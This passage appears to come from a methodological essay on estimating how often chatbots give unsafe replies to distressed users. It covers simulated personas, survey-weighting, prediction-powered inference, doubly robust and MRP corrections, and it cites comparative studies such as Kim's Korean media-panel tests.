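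These two errors could push an unsafe-reply rate in opposite directions. If a chatbot handles severe distress worse than mild distress, personas labeled mild will make the rate for mildly distressed users too high. But depression is easy to recognize in a patient with every symptom, so personas who show them all could make the rate too low. Suppose a quarter of the distressed young users in cell B mention only poor sleep and exhaustion, and the chatbot gives them unsafe replies 20% of the time because it misses their depression. The rest show all the symptoms and get unsafe replies 4% of the time. The true rate is 8%, but a test in which every persona shows all the symptoms would give 4%. Which error is larger depends on how the chatbot fails, and evaluators can't determine that without including personas who show only some symptoms.

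The second problem appeared in an experiment where an AI interviewer questioned simulated patients and a model rated their symptoms from the transcripts. When the patients were given only a severity level, they had almost all of the first eight symptoms, so an assessor that reported every symptom in every patient would have done just as well. The researchers then gave the models symptom profiles from real survey respondents to act out. The patients now lacked 18.8% of those eight symptoms and showed half to two-thirds of the variety in the real profiles. A safety tester could likewise give personas real combinations of symptoms instead of the label "distressed".

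### Realistic conversations, unrealistic population

A clinician who reads a transcript can judge whether a patient might talk like that, but not how many patients do. If a test contained 100 copies of one real patient's conversation, clinicians would correctly rate all 100 as realistic, even though the set would be a poor sample of patients. High ratings from experts therefore can't show that a whole set of simulated users is realistic. ImpactBench used such ratings to choose the model that plays its users.

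In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) found that 97.3% of simulated patients with elevated scores satisfied a basic rule for diagnosing depression, so they would have looked realistic individually. But 18.2% of all simulated patients reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults. A third of the simulated patients moved to a different severity category when the model answered the same prompt again.

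An excess like this makes the unsafe-reply rate too high if distressed users get unsafe replies more often. In the running example, increasing the share of distressed users from 7.5% to 18.2% would raise the overall rate from 1.43% to 2.04%. Weighting by age and sex wouldn't correct this.

There is no agreed standard for judging how realistic even a single simulated conversation is. *VERA-MH* notes that the clinicians who rate simulated chats may be most familiar with therapy transcripts, while people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A simulated user who opens up gradually and thoughtfully, as a therapy client might, could be rated highly realistic but be unlike most chatbot users.

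### Testing a whole set of simulated users

A population-level test compares a set of simulated conversations with a set of real ones. The simplest compares the share of conversations in each set that show some behavior, such as asking again after a refusal. A classifier trained to separate real from simulated conversations can use any difference between them, including one that has nothing to do with safety. Sorting conversations into groups, as Mehri and colleagues did, also shows which kinds of behavior are missing from the simulated set and which appear only there.

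Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested measures of how well simulated users match real ones. They planted ten faults in simulated users working with AI agents on documents, apps and other products. For example, they told some users to approve broken work and made others stop early or pursue a different goal. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten by combining comparisons of whole populations with checks on whether each simulated user kept the goals, requirements and manner of a particular real user.

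Checks on individual simulated users were necessary because a fault can make the population look more realistic. The unaltered simulated users wrote more messages on average than real users, so cutting their sessions short brought the average closer to the real one. None of the population measures detected the early stopping.

Their results also suggest how many sessions a test needs. They compared sets of 100 sessions and scored how well each population measure distinguished faulty sets from unaltered ones, with 0.5 equal to guessing. When the fault was that simulated users revealed all requirements at the start, the best measure scored 0.96 if every user had the fault, 0.78 if half did and 0.56 if a tenth did. A hundred sessions can therefore reveal a fault that affects everyone but will often miss one that affects a minority. More sessions would not always help, because when up to half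 of the users approved broken work, the best measure scored slightly below 0.5, meaning that it tended to rate the faulty sets as better.

Standard sampling theory gives the number of conversations needed to compare real and simulated users on a single behavior. If 10% of real users repeat a request after a refusal and 5% of simulated users do, a tester needs about 430 conversations from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 1% of real users do something, the tester needs about 300 real conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume independent conversations, so running the same few personas repeatedly provides less information than the number of conversations suggests.

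Sorting conversations into many groups requires far more conversations. When two sets of conversations come from the same population, chance alone produces a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly the number of groups divided by four times the number of conversations in each set. With 500 groups and 5,000 conversations, that is 0.025, so the small difference that Mehri and colleagues measured between two sets of real users may be entirely due to chance. With 500 conversations, it would be about 0.25, as large as the gap between real users and the best simulator on coding. A company with only 500 real conversations could use 50 groups and keep the chance divergence at 0.025. In the study, the simulators ranked almost exactly the same with 50 groups as with 500.

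The choice of behaviors to compare matters as much as the number of sessions. For a safety test, the most useful behaviors are those likely to precede an unsafe reply, such as hiding distress, asking again after a refusal or following bad advice. The tester should also compare simulated users with real conversations that weren't used to build the simulator, because a simulator can match the conversations it was tuned on and still fail to match new ones.

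## Correcting simulated results with a sample of real users

After weighting, response error still leaves the company's estimate at 1.40% instead of the true 2.16%. The company can measure this error by having reviewers read some real conversations.

Suppose they read a random sample from each cell and, to keep the arithmetic simple, find unsafe replies at exactly the true rates of 1%, 12%, 2% and 6%. The personas' rates were 1%, 8%, 1% and 5%, so they were too low by 0, 4, 1 and 1 points. Adding these errors, each counted at its cell's share of users, gives

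1.40% + (0.36 × 0%) + (0.04 × 4%) + (0.57 × 1%) + (0.03 × 1%) = 2.16%.

The answer is right, but it doesn't depend on the personas. For cell B, the calculation starts with 8% and adds 12% − 8%, so the 8% drops out. A simulated rate of 30% would have given the same result. When the real and simulated conversations are separate samples, the corrected rate in each cell is the rate the reviewers found, and the company could have skipped the simulation.

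The estimate is also only as precise as one from the real conversations alone. With 100 reviewed conversations per cell, the standard error is 0.89 percentage points, so a 95% interval around 2.16% runs from about 0.4% to 3.9%. The estimate is sensitive to cell C, where reviewers would find only two unsafe conversations on average. About 13% of the time they would find none, which would lower the estimate by 1.14 points.

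The uncorrected estimate of 1.40% is no less accurate than the corrected one. Its response error of 0.76 points and standard error of 0.46 points combine to a typical total error of 0.89 points. So reading 400 conversations hasn't improved the company's accuracy, but the company now has an interval that allows for all of the error. If the reviewers instead read about 235 conversations from cell C, 106 from A, 38 from B and 21 from D, the corrected estimate's standard error would fall to 0.68 points, though they would learn less about distressed users.

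Simulated results can drop out of a corrected estimate, and this is easy to overlook. Tigre and Souto withdrew a correction they had used earlier after finding that its estimate of the response error canceled out of their formula. The correction had often seemed to work because most of the estimate came from the average of the real answers.

### Pairing each prediction with a real person

Simulated users can add information if the company has a prediction for each individual. Suppose it builds a persona from what it knows about each reviewed user, such as age and the topics of earlier conversations, and has a model play that persona with the chatbot. It does the same for many other users from the same population, whose conversations nobody reads. Let *y* be 1 if the real conversation was unsafe and 0 if it wasn't, and let *f* be the result with the matching persona. With *n* reviewed users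 and *N* others, the estimate is

(average of *f* over the *N* users) + (average of *y* − *f* over the *n* reviewed users).

This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines many predictions with a correction learned from a smaller set of real outcomes. If the personas' predictions are 0.76 points too low on average, adding the average of *y* − *f* corrects for that. The estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, provided both groups of users are random samples from the same population.

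Good predictions also make the estimate more precise. The reviewed conversations are used only to estimate the average of *y* − *f*, which varies less than *y* if the predictions track the real outcomes closely enough. When *N* is large, the variance of the estimate is about Var(*y* − *f*)/*n*, compared with Var(*y*)/*n* for an estimate from the reviewed conversations alone.

Weak predictions can add more noise than they remove. A tuned version called PPI++ therefore multiplies each prediction by a number λ:

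(average of λ*f* over the *N* users) + (average of *y* − λ*f* over the *n* reviewed users).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the predictions. When *N* is large, the best value is Cov(*y*, *f*)/Var(*f*), the slope of the regression line that predicts *y* from *f*.

Survey statisticians have used these formulas for decades. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI estimate of a mean is identical to the difference estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The tuned version is the generalized regression estimator, with λ as the regression slope. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the name PPI, acknowledges the link to the difference estimator. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) starts from the same formula and notes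 that it is unbiased however poor the predictions are.

The main practical difference between traditional survey estimation and prediction-powered inference (PPI) is where the predictions come from. Survey statisticians usually predict an outcome from facts such as age and income, using a model they can inspect. PPI can use predictions from any source, including a language model whose workings are unknown. Mozer argues that PPI users should borrow survey statisticians' tools for dividing reviewers' time between groups, matching samples to population totals and checking whether errors differ between groups.

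### How much the predictions are worth

With the best λ and many predictions, the variance falls to Var(*y*)(1 − *r*²)/*n*, where *r* is the correlation between real and predicted outcomes. A sample of *n* real people then gives the same precision as *n*/(1 − *r*²) would without predictions. Even a poor predictor helps a little, but a large gain requires a very good one. For example, 400 reviewed conversations are equivalent to 417 if *r* is 0.2, 533 if it is 0.5, and about 2,100 if it is 0.9.

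Tuning is essential when the predictor is poor. If real and predicted outcomes vary equally, ordinary PPI has a variance of 2(1 − *r*)Var(*y*)/*n*. At a correlation of *r* = 0.2, 400 conversations then give only as much precision as 250 would without the predictions. Untuned predictions improve precision only when the correlation exceeds 0.5.

A correlation of even 0.2 could be hard to reach in a safety test, because unsafe replies are rare and chance has a large effect on who gets one. Suppose the simulation gave the exact risk in each of the example's four cells, and everyone in a cell had the same risk. The correlation between a user's risk and the actual outcome would still be only 0.15, so 400 real conversations would give the precision of 409. Weighting a random sample of real conversations by cell would provide the same gain without simulation. Further improvement would require personas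 that predict which people within a cell are more likely to get unsafe replies.

The company would also need to run each persona many times and use the share of unsafe conversations as its prediction, because the result of a single simulated conversation is mostly chance. Even if the simulated users had exactly the right risks, the correlation between a single simulated result and the real outcome would be only about 0.02.

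The gains are also modest for surveys. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 37 opinion questions from one US survey and 46 health questions from another. It used about three million census records as the large set of people with predictions but no answers. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by 7.5% for opinions and 12.2% for health. The best language-model predictions increased it by less than 3% for both, roughly the gain expected from a correlation of 0.16 between predictions and answers.

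Language models did better where there was little earlier data. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with their actual answers, about the same as for a conventional statistical model trained on 1,000 answers. So a company with a new safety measure might start with simulated users. Once reviewers have read enough conversations, the company should also try predicting unsafe replies with a conventional model, which may do better and cost less.

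### Training the simulator or correcting its results

A company can use real answers to improve the simulator or to correct its results. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested both on three US survey questions, one each about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers in four ways, using small open models and GPT-4o mini, then corrected each set of results with answers from 100 real people. The table shows how far the estimated averages were from the true ones, as a percentage of the true value.

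| How the model simulated answers | No correction | Ordinary correction (λ = 1) | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the survey's earlier answers | 35% | 7% | 2.8% |
| After training on other survey questions | 86% | 19% | 3.5% |
| From demographic profiles | 56% | 11% | 4.3% |
| From personas based on each person's past answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% |

Without correction, all four did worse on average than a crude baseline, which was off by 24%. The baseline used the previous day's answers for diet and random answers for the other two questions.

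The tuned correction greatly reduced the error, but mostly by relying on the 100 people. The average λ was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the simulated answers had little influence. Adding the simulated answers raised the effective sample size by an average of about 7% with personas and less with the other methods. The largest gain was 14%, for personas on the diet question. The ordinary correction reduced the effective sample size by an average of 32% to 43%, so averaging the 100 real answers alone would have worked better.

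Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 real answers to the diet question between training and correction. The average error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using more for training improved precision slightly but increased the error. They recommend using most real answers for correction, but warn that the best split will vary.

The same real answers can't be used both to train a model and to correct its results without extra steps. A model usually predicts the answers it was trained on better than new ones, so correcting it with those answers would make its errors look smaller than they are. One solution is cross-fitting, which divides the real answers into groups and predicts each group with a model trained only on the others.

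### One correction for everyone can make groups worse

Correcting the overall average can make the results for some groups less accurate. Krsteski and colleagues adjusted all the simulated diets to match the corrected population average. This reduced the error by 34% to 49% for six of the seven groups they checked, but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

The same thing would happen in the running example if reviewers read a random sample of all users' conversations and found that the personas' overall rate was 0.76 percentage points too low. Adding 0.76 to every cell gives the right population rate, because 0.76 is the average of the cell errors weighted by each cell's share of users. But it also raises cell A's rate to 1.76%, when 1% was already correct, and leaves cell B's at 8.76%, still far below the true 12%.

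Applying the same correction to two groups also can't fix a comparison between them. Mozer shows this for an experiment in which a language model scores both groups' outcomes. The correction cancels when one group's result is subtracted from the other's, so any difference between the model's errors on the two groups remains. Collecting more real outcomes doesn't remove that difference. The solution is to correct each group separately.

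A company comparing two chatbot versions therefore needs to review real conversations with both. Suppose the true rate is 2.16% with the old version and 2.10% with the new one, but the simulated rates are 1.40% and 1.10%. The simulated improvement is 0.30 points, five times the true improvement of 0.06. Adding the old version's error of 0.76 points to both simulated rates leaves the improvement at 0.30. The new version's error is 1.00 point, which the company can learn only from real conversations with that version.

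The correction can also go out of date. Mozer points out that providers often update language models without notice. If one version made the predictions for the reviewed users and a later version made the rest, the error measured for the first may not apply to the second. A company should keep the simulator fixed until the test is complete, or measure the error again after an update.

### Borrowing information from other groups

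Correcting each group separately is safer, but each correction rests on fewer conversations. If errors are similar across several groups, combining those groups gives a more stable estimate. Simulated users can also help in this way when nobody has matched them to individual people.

In the example, the company might assume that the personas are off by the same amount in both undistressed cells. With 100 real conversations from each cell, the observed errors are 0 in cell A and 1 point in cell C, so the company would add their average, 0.5 points, to both. The population estimate becomes about 2.06%, and its standard error falls from 0.89 to 0.82 points. The assumption is wrong, but it adds only 0.1 points of bias, so the estimate is slightly more accurate overall. If the true errors in the two cells had been very different, the estimate would have been less accurate. The Fay–Herriot model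 and other multilevel models are more careful ways to balance bias against variance.

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether a correction learned in some countries works in others. Six language models from four families answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the share choosing each answer with real survey results and found that 58% of the variance in the errors was common to all six models. Averaging several models can't remove an error they share. But 65% of this common part was also constant across countries, so researchers could measure that constant part in one country and remove it from the results in another.

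For each question, Zerhoudi measured the models' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Applying corrections from unrelated questions raised the error to 24.6 points, so the improvement depended on having real answers to the same question. The correction helped most on questions where the errors were most similar across the seven countries. Where the errors varied most, it reduced the average error by only about two points.

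For a chatbot, this suggests measuring the personas' error on a particular kind of unsafe reply in a few countries and using it to correct results in other countries. An error measured for bad medical advice probably wouldn't help correct results for encouragement of delusions. An error of 13 points is still large, and would be greater than an unsafe-reply rate of a few percent, though errors on rare outcomes would presumably be smaller to begin with.

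Disagreement between models can help decide where to collect real data, but mainly for comparisons. In Zerhoudi's data, it distinguished wrong estimates from acceptable ones with a score of 0.87 for differences between countries and 0.71 for single countries (0.5 is guessing). Disagreement can't reveal an error that all the models share, but part of that error cancels in a difference. Even for differences, estimates the models agreed on were often wrong. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share of comparisons off by more than 10 points, among those that could be judged, fell only from 64% to 55%.

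Most of this evidence concerns survey answers. Zerhoudi also studied recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. All the simulators overstated people's engagement, and their errors were smaller for differences than for levels. Several simulators may therefore share an error in conversation too.

### When the reviewed users are unrepresentative

All these corrections assume that the real conversations represent the target population. This assumption can fail when users must agree before anyone reads their conversations, because those who agree may differ from those who refuse. If distressed users refuse more often, the reviewed conversations will underrepresent them.

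Doubly robust estimation deals with this by combining two models. A response model estimates how likely each invited user is to take part. An outcome model estimates each user's risk of an unsafe reply, using the user's attributes and, if available, the result with a matching persona. The calculation starts with the predicted risk for everyone invited. For each user who took part, it adds

(actual outcome − predicted risk) / probability of taking part.

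The method then averages the errors over everyone invited. A participant who had a 25% chance of taking part has their error counted four times, because they represent themselves and three similar people who refused.

The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is right on average in large samples if either model is correct. For a group of similar users, the bias is

(1 − true participation rate / estimated participation rate) × (predicted risk − true risk).

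If either factor is zero, so is the bias. When both models are slightly wrong, the bias can still be small. Suppose the outcome model predicts a risk of 8% for cell B when the true risk is 12%, and the response model estimates participation at 50% when it is really 40%. The bias is (1 − 40/50) × (8% − 12%), or −0.8 points, compared with −4 points for the outcome model alone.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to ratings of AI systems. Its personas describe raters rather than users, so a judge model scores replies as if it were a person with a given background. The method combines these scores with real people's ratings, which may come from an unrepresentative group or be incomplete because raters skipped sensitive material. In tests on invented data and on partly simulated versions of two real datasets, the intervals from tuned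 PPI often missed the true average once the real ratings were skewed. The doubly robust intervals remained reliable under greater skew.

The correction still assumes that people with the same recorded attributes would rate the same reply alike, whether or not they belong to the target population. For example, if many users have been depressed but the crowdworkers who rate mental-health conversations never have, and nobody recorded this, the correction will miss any resulting difference in ratings.

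Tigre and Souto set stricter conditions for correcting a simulated panel. The company needs a list of everyone it invited, with each person's attributes and a stored model prediction. It also needs a record of who took part and their real outcomes. Everyone must have some chance of taking part. Among people with the same recorded attributes and prediction, those who took part must have the same average outcomes as those who didn't. The company can't make this correction if it buys a ready-made panel of 200 people and doesn't know who declined to join.

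In tests on synthetic data, with most settings run 2,000 times, the method's average bias was below 0.03 on the scale of the outcome when at least one model was right and participation didn't depend on the outcome itself. When only the outcome model was right, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. When both models were wrong, the bias ranged from 0.06 to 0.27, and in three of the four settings almost no interval contained the true value.

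In another test, Tigre and Souto took real survey answers paired with simulated ones, hid some of the real answers and tried to recover the average. They used the 2016 survey of party ratings and a dataset of answers from 2,058 people about purchases and economic choices. When the chance that an answer was hidden depended only on recorded information, the estimated party ratings were off by less than 0.03 points out of 100 on average, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. When that chance depended on the answer itself, the ratings were off by more than five points, and the true value fell within fewer than 1% of the intervals for party ratings and 1% to 4% of those for the purchase and economic questions.

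Participation in a chatbot study could easily depend on the outcome. A user whose conversation took a disturbing turn may be embarrassed to share it. If users with unsafe conversations agree half as often as everyone else, the rate among reviewed conversations will be about 1.1% instead of 2.16%. Adjusting for age and distress won't fix this, because participation depends on what happened in the conversation. Companies can avoid the problem by choosing conversations at random from all those they are allowed to review, without asking for further consent that only some users will give. Where they have to ask, they should try to find out why people refuse and show how the estimate would change under different assumptions about those who do.

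### Why more simulated users don't help

Running more simulated conversations reduces only chance error. In the example, 1,000 conversations give a weighted estimate of 1.40% with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 2.3%, which includes the true rate of 2.16%. With 100,000 conversations divided the same way, the interval would be about 1.3% to 1.5%. It would no longer include the true rate, because the response error would still be 0.76 points.

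In Zerhoudi's comparisons of average answers, chance accounted for about 9% of one model's squared error and 1% or less for the other five, so even unlimited runs would have removed little of the error.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, turn this problem into a way of setting honest intervals. They limit the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to allow for the model's usual response error. To choose the number, they use past questions with known human answers:

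1. For each past question, calculate an interval from the first *k* simulated answers, using a formula that makes it somewhat wider than usual.
2. Check how often these intervals miss the average human answer.
3. Increase *k* until the misses exceed half the permitted rate, such as 2.5% for a 95% interval.
4. For a new question of the same kind, use the largest *k* that passed.

The limit is half the permitted rate because the human averages are only estimates. When an interval misses the true value, the human sample's average falls on the side of the true value away from the interval about half the time, and the interval then misses that average too. Otherwise, the average may fall inside the interval, so that the miss is not counted. The observed misses can therefore be as few as half of the real ones.

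Dividing the chosen *k* by the factor used to widen the intervals gives an effective human sample size, a rough estimate of how many real respondents would provide as much information as the model. Huang and colleagues tested eight models on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, with an effective sample size of about 58 people. On the mathematics questions, where the models had to imitate students' right and wrong answers, no model exceeded about 20. The intervals missed about as often as permitted, or less often. None of the eight is a leading model today, so newer models might have larger effective sample sizes, but the number of answers generated would still be a poor guide to those sizes.

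If simulated chatbot users also provided only as much information as about 58 real people, the company could learn little about rare failures. At a 2% unsafe-reply rate, 58 real conversations would include about one with an unsafe reply, and the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. A sample of that size might be enough to detect a chatbot that often fails, but not to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%.

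The method also doesn't correct the estimate, which may still be too high or too low. It puts a suitably wide interval around the estimate, and its guarantee holds on average across questions similar to the past ones. A company could use results from earlier chatbot versions, other countries or other types of unsafe reply as its past questions, if it had both simulated and real rates for each. It would need many of them, because with fewer than 40, a single miss would exceed the 2.5% limit.

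## Using persona results where few or no real users were observed

Suppose no distressed user under 30 agrees to let reviewers read their conversations. The company then has unsafe-reply rates from real users for cells A, C and D (1%, 2% and 6%), but only the personas' rate of 8% for cell B. Personas are most promising in cases like this because a tester can write one for any group, including people who never answer surveys or share their chats.

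The company could also ignore the personas and estimate cell B from the other three cells, as MRP does. The personas are useful only if they improve on that estimate. The best test of this used survey questions about media use in South Korea, not conversations with a chatbot.

### A panel worse than the national average

In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and EXAONE, a model from the Korean company LG, answer questions from the Korea Media Panel Survey, a yearly survey of about 4,000 households. Each model played about 8,000 of the NVIDIA personas that Song and Hong had compared with official statistics, and answered eight yes-or-no questions about whether the person used services such as video streaming, messaging apps and generative AI. Kim and Cho compared the answers with the real survey in 14 cells, formed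 by sex and seven age bands.

The average error per cell was 18.3 percentage points for Gemini and 15.1 for EXAONE. Using the national average for every cell would have given an error of 11.6 points, so the group differences the personas showed made the estimates worse. Gemini exaggerated the link between youth and the use of digital services. Its estimates of video streaming were within 3 points for people under 40 but 64 points too low for people in their 60s. EXAONE's errors depended less on age.

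Kim and Cho then used about 2,600 real respondents to learn how each model's error changed with age, and subtracted the predicted error. Measured against the remaining respondents, the error fell to 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.4 for EXAONE. But averaging the 2,600 real respondents' answers in each cell gave an error of 3.6 points.

The correction looked more useful for cells with no real respondents. Its error there was 6.2 points for Gemini and 5.7 for EXAONE, compared with 8.6 for a regression that used the age and sex of real respondents in the other cells. That regression is a fairly weak baseline, though, and Kim and Cho did not compare the personas with MRP.

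### Ten methods on the same small samples

Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared the same personas with stronger alternatives. Kim registered the methods and the rule for declaring a winner before running the comparison, but already knew the data from the earlier study and a small pilot.

Kim drew samples of about 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 people from the 8,675 in the 2024 survey, and treated each sample as the only real data available. Kim then used ten methods to estimate the rate in each of the 14 cells, and compared the estimates with the full survey. Kim repeated this 200 times at each sample size, giving every method the same samples. The main results use six of the eight questions, because the previous year's survey lacked the other two. The table shows the average error per cell in percentage points, with EXAONE simulating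 the personas.

| Method | 50 people | 100 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average, used for every cell | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.3 |
| Each cell's own average | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Raking | 13.0 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Regression on age and sex | 10.6 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Pooling toward a common average | 10.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| MRP | 8.8 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Persona rates, updated with the sample | 10.3 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
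| Persona rates, corrected for bias | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Previous year's survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Previous year's survey, updated with the sample | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

With 100 respondents, MRP was as accurate as the cells' own averages would be with about 384. Kim had predicted that those averages would match MRP's accuracy somewhere between 200 and 400 respondents, but MRP was still more accurate at 800. The corrected personas matched MRP at 50 respondents and then improved little, because the correction assumes that the error changes linearly with age, and more data can't fix errors that don't follow that pattern. By 400 respondents, the corrected personas were less accurate than the cells' own averages.

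The previous year's survey did better than the other methods when their samples were small, but it had 9,699 respondents. When Kim limited it to the same number of people as the other methods, MRP beat it at every sample size. A company that already has many reviewed conversations from an earlier test should still start with those, provided the chatbot and its users haven't changed much.

Even very small human samples can be more accurate than synthetic answers. *Synthetic social data* (2025) reports that the average answer of 16 randomly chosen people was closer to the population average than synthetic data was in over 86% of cases. Samples from a single demographic group were usually closer too. Estimating rare outcomes, such as unsafe replies, requires larger samples.

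### Three ways to use persona results for a missing cell

Kim then removed each of the 14 cells from the samples in turn and estimated it from the other 13, with and without the personas. The results depended heavily on how the calculation used the persona rates.

One way is to use the persona rate as a fixed prior, a starting estimate that real data then update. If *s* is the persona rate in a cell, *n* the number of real respondents there and *y* the number who said yes, then

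estimate = (*y* + *k* × *s*) / (*n* + *k*).

The persona rate counts as *k* real respondents. If *k* is 50 and reviewers found 12 unsafe conversations among the 100 they read in cell B, the estimate would be (12 + 50 × 8%) / 150, or 10.7%. If they read no conversations from cell B, *y* and *n* are both zero and the estimate is the persona rate, 8%, whatever *k* is and however many conversations they read in other cells. In Kim's data, this method's error was 14.4 points with either 50 or 800 respondents. The average of the observed cells would have been a better estimate. When Kim used the previous year's survey as a fixed prior, the method also returned it unchanged, but that survey was already accurate.

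Another way is bias correction. The method compares persona rates with real rates in the observed cells, fits a line that predicts the error from age, and subtracts the predicted error in the missing cell:

estimate = *s* − (*a* + *b* × age).

This reduced the error to 9.5 points with 50 respondents, almost five points better than the fixed prior with the same personas. But *a* and *b* come from a small sample, so the correction adds noise, and it is worthwhile when the bias it removes is larger than that noise. When Kim corrected the previous year's survey in the same way, the error rose from 3.7 points to 5.6 with 100 respondents, and fell to 3.3 only with 800.

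The persona rates can also go into the MRP model as a covariate, meaning one more piece of information for predicting the real rate:

log-odds of the real rate = baseline + sex effect + age effect + *g* × (log-odds of *s* − average log-odds of *s*).

The model learns *g* from the observed cells, then applies it to the persona rate in the missing cell. If *g* is zero, the model is ordinary MRP. The table shows the errors for missing cells. The fixed prior and bias correction in the table use EXAONE.

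| Method | 50 people | 200 people | 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the observed cells | 13.7 | 12.5 | 12.1 |
| Persona rate as a fixed prior | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Persona rate with bias correction | 9.5 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| MRP | 11.1 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Strengthened MRP | 9.9 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| MRP with EXAONE as a covariate | 10.3 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| MRP with Gemini as a covariate | 8.3 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
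| Previous year's survey | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The registered comparison covered only two persona methods, the fixed prior and the bias correction. In 40 comparisons with methods that used only the sample, they won ten and lost 22, and eight were too close to call. All ten wins were against simple pooling toward a common average. Bias correction came closest to beating MRP when there were 50 respondents. It had a lower error than MRP in 92.5% of the repetitions, but Kim's rule required 97.5%.

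Kim added the strengthened MRP and the covariate models after seeing these results. The strengthened MRP lets neighboring age bands resemble one another and lets the gap between men and women vary with age. It removed most of the advantage that bias correction had with 50 respondents. Using Gemini as a covariate still did better than the strengthened MRP in missing cells at samples of up to 400. With 50 and 100 respondents, the difference was at least one point, Kim's threshold for practical importance. These are the most encouraging results for personas, but they need repeating on new data because Kim designed the model after the registered test.

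The ranking also depends on whether methods are judged by their average error or their largest error. With 50 respondents, the fixed prior had the highest average error, but its worst cell was off by 42 points, compared with 50 for MRP. A company mainly worried about badly misjudging one group might not choose the method with the lowest average error.

### Why a covariate can help when its levels are wrong

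Suppose personas in three groups have unsafe-reply rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The rates for real users in the first two groups are 10% and 25%, and nobody has observed the third. The fixed prior gives 90% for the third group. Subtracting the average error in the first two groups, 12.5 percentage points, gives 77.5%.

On the log-odds scale, the difference between the first two groups is twice as large for the personas as for real users, so a model using only the persona rates sets *g* to 0.5. Its baseline adjusts for the persona rates being too high overall, and it then predicts 50% for the third group. The model would still have worked if the persona rates had been far too high everywhere, or if they had exaggerated every difference by the same factor. If the persona rates had no relation to the real ones, *g* should come out close to zero.

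With a small sample, chance could make useless personas look informative, so Kim's model assumes *g* is probably small unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. In simulations with this setting and up to 100 respondents, useless personas raised the error by at most about 0.3 points.

The covariate model may also explain why Gemini became the more useful of the two models. After bias correction, its estimates were slightly worse than EXAONE's, but Gemini had exaggerated age differences, and *g* can shrink an exaggerated pattern. Kawano and colleagues found something similar with their benchmark questions. Two earlier models' answers predicted individual results about equally well (correlations of 0.31 and 0.33). But when each model's average accuracy on each question type was used as a covariate, one reduced the error from 8.2 points to 7.2 and the other only to 7.8. A company choosing between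 simulators should therefore test each one in the statistical model it plans to use.

### Teenagers missing from the personas

The survey's youngest age band covers ages 10 to 19, but the youngest persona in the Korean set is 19, so the synthetic "teens" were all 19. EXAONE's estimates for them differed from the answers of real 19-year-olds by 7.5 points on average, from those of the full 10-to-19 band by 11.8, and from those of people aged 10 to 18 by 12.9. The first figure is uncertain because only 75 real respondents were 19, but the three figures are in the order we would expect from the age mismatch.

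Weighting can't fix this lack of overlap, which is easy to miss because the table of cells shows hundreds of personas under "teens".

Kim had overlooked the mismatch when registering the comparison. With the two teenage cells excluded, bias correction beat ordinary MRP with 50 respondents by 2.5 points. Against the strengthened MRP, its advantage shrank to 1.0 point and no longer met Kim's rule.

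Other ready-made persona sets have the same limit. NVIDIA describes its Singapore and Japanese sets as focused on adults only. A company whose chatbot is open to teenagers should check the age range of its personas before it defines the cells. It can then report a rate for adults only, or write teenage personas and check them against real teenagers. Kim did not test whether a model can play younger people well.

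### Intervals that are too narrow

In Kim's comparison, no method's 95% intervals contained the true value as often as they should. When the sample could include every cell, MRP's intervals contained the full survey's figure 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data narrowed the intervals but did not remove errors in the model. When Kim used the 2024 samples to estimate the 2025 rates, coverage fell from 69% with 50 respondents to 52% with 800.

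Adding the personas as a covariate didn't solve the problem. When every cell could be sampled, the resulting intervals contained the survey's figure 80% to 89% of the time. For missing cells, the intervals around Gemini's fixed prior contained it only 53% to 56% of the time.

With 100 respondents, MRP's intervals contained the survey's figure only 68% of the time in the quarter of cells with rates closest to 0% or 100%. This is the result most relevant to safety testing, because unsafe-reply rates are nearly always in that range. Kim didn't establish the cause. The model may have smoothed too much, or the cause may be that it estimated unweighted rates while Kim compared them with weighted ones, which differed by about two points on average.

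### From media use to unsafe replies

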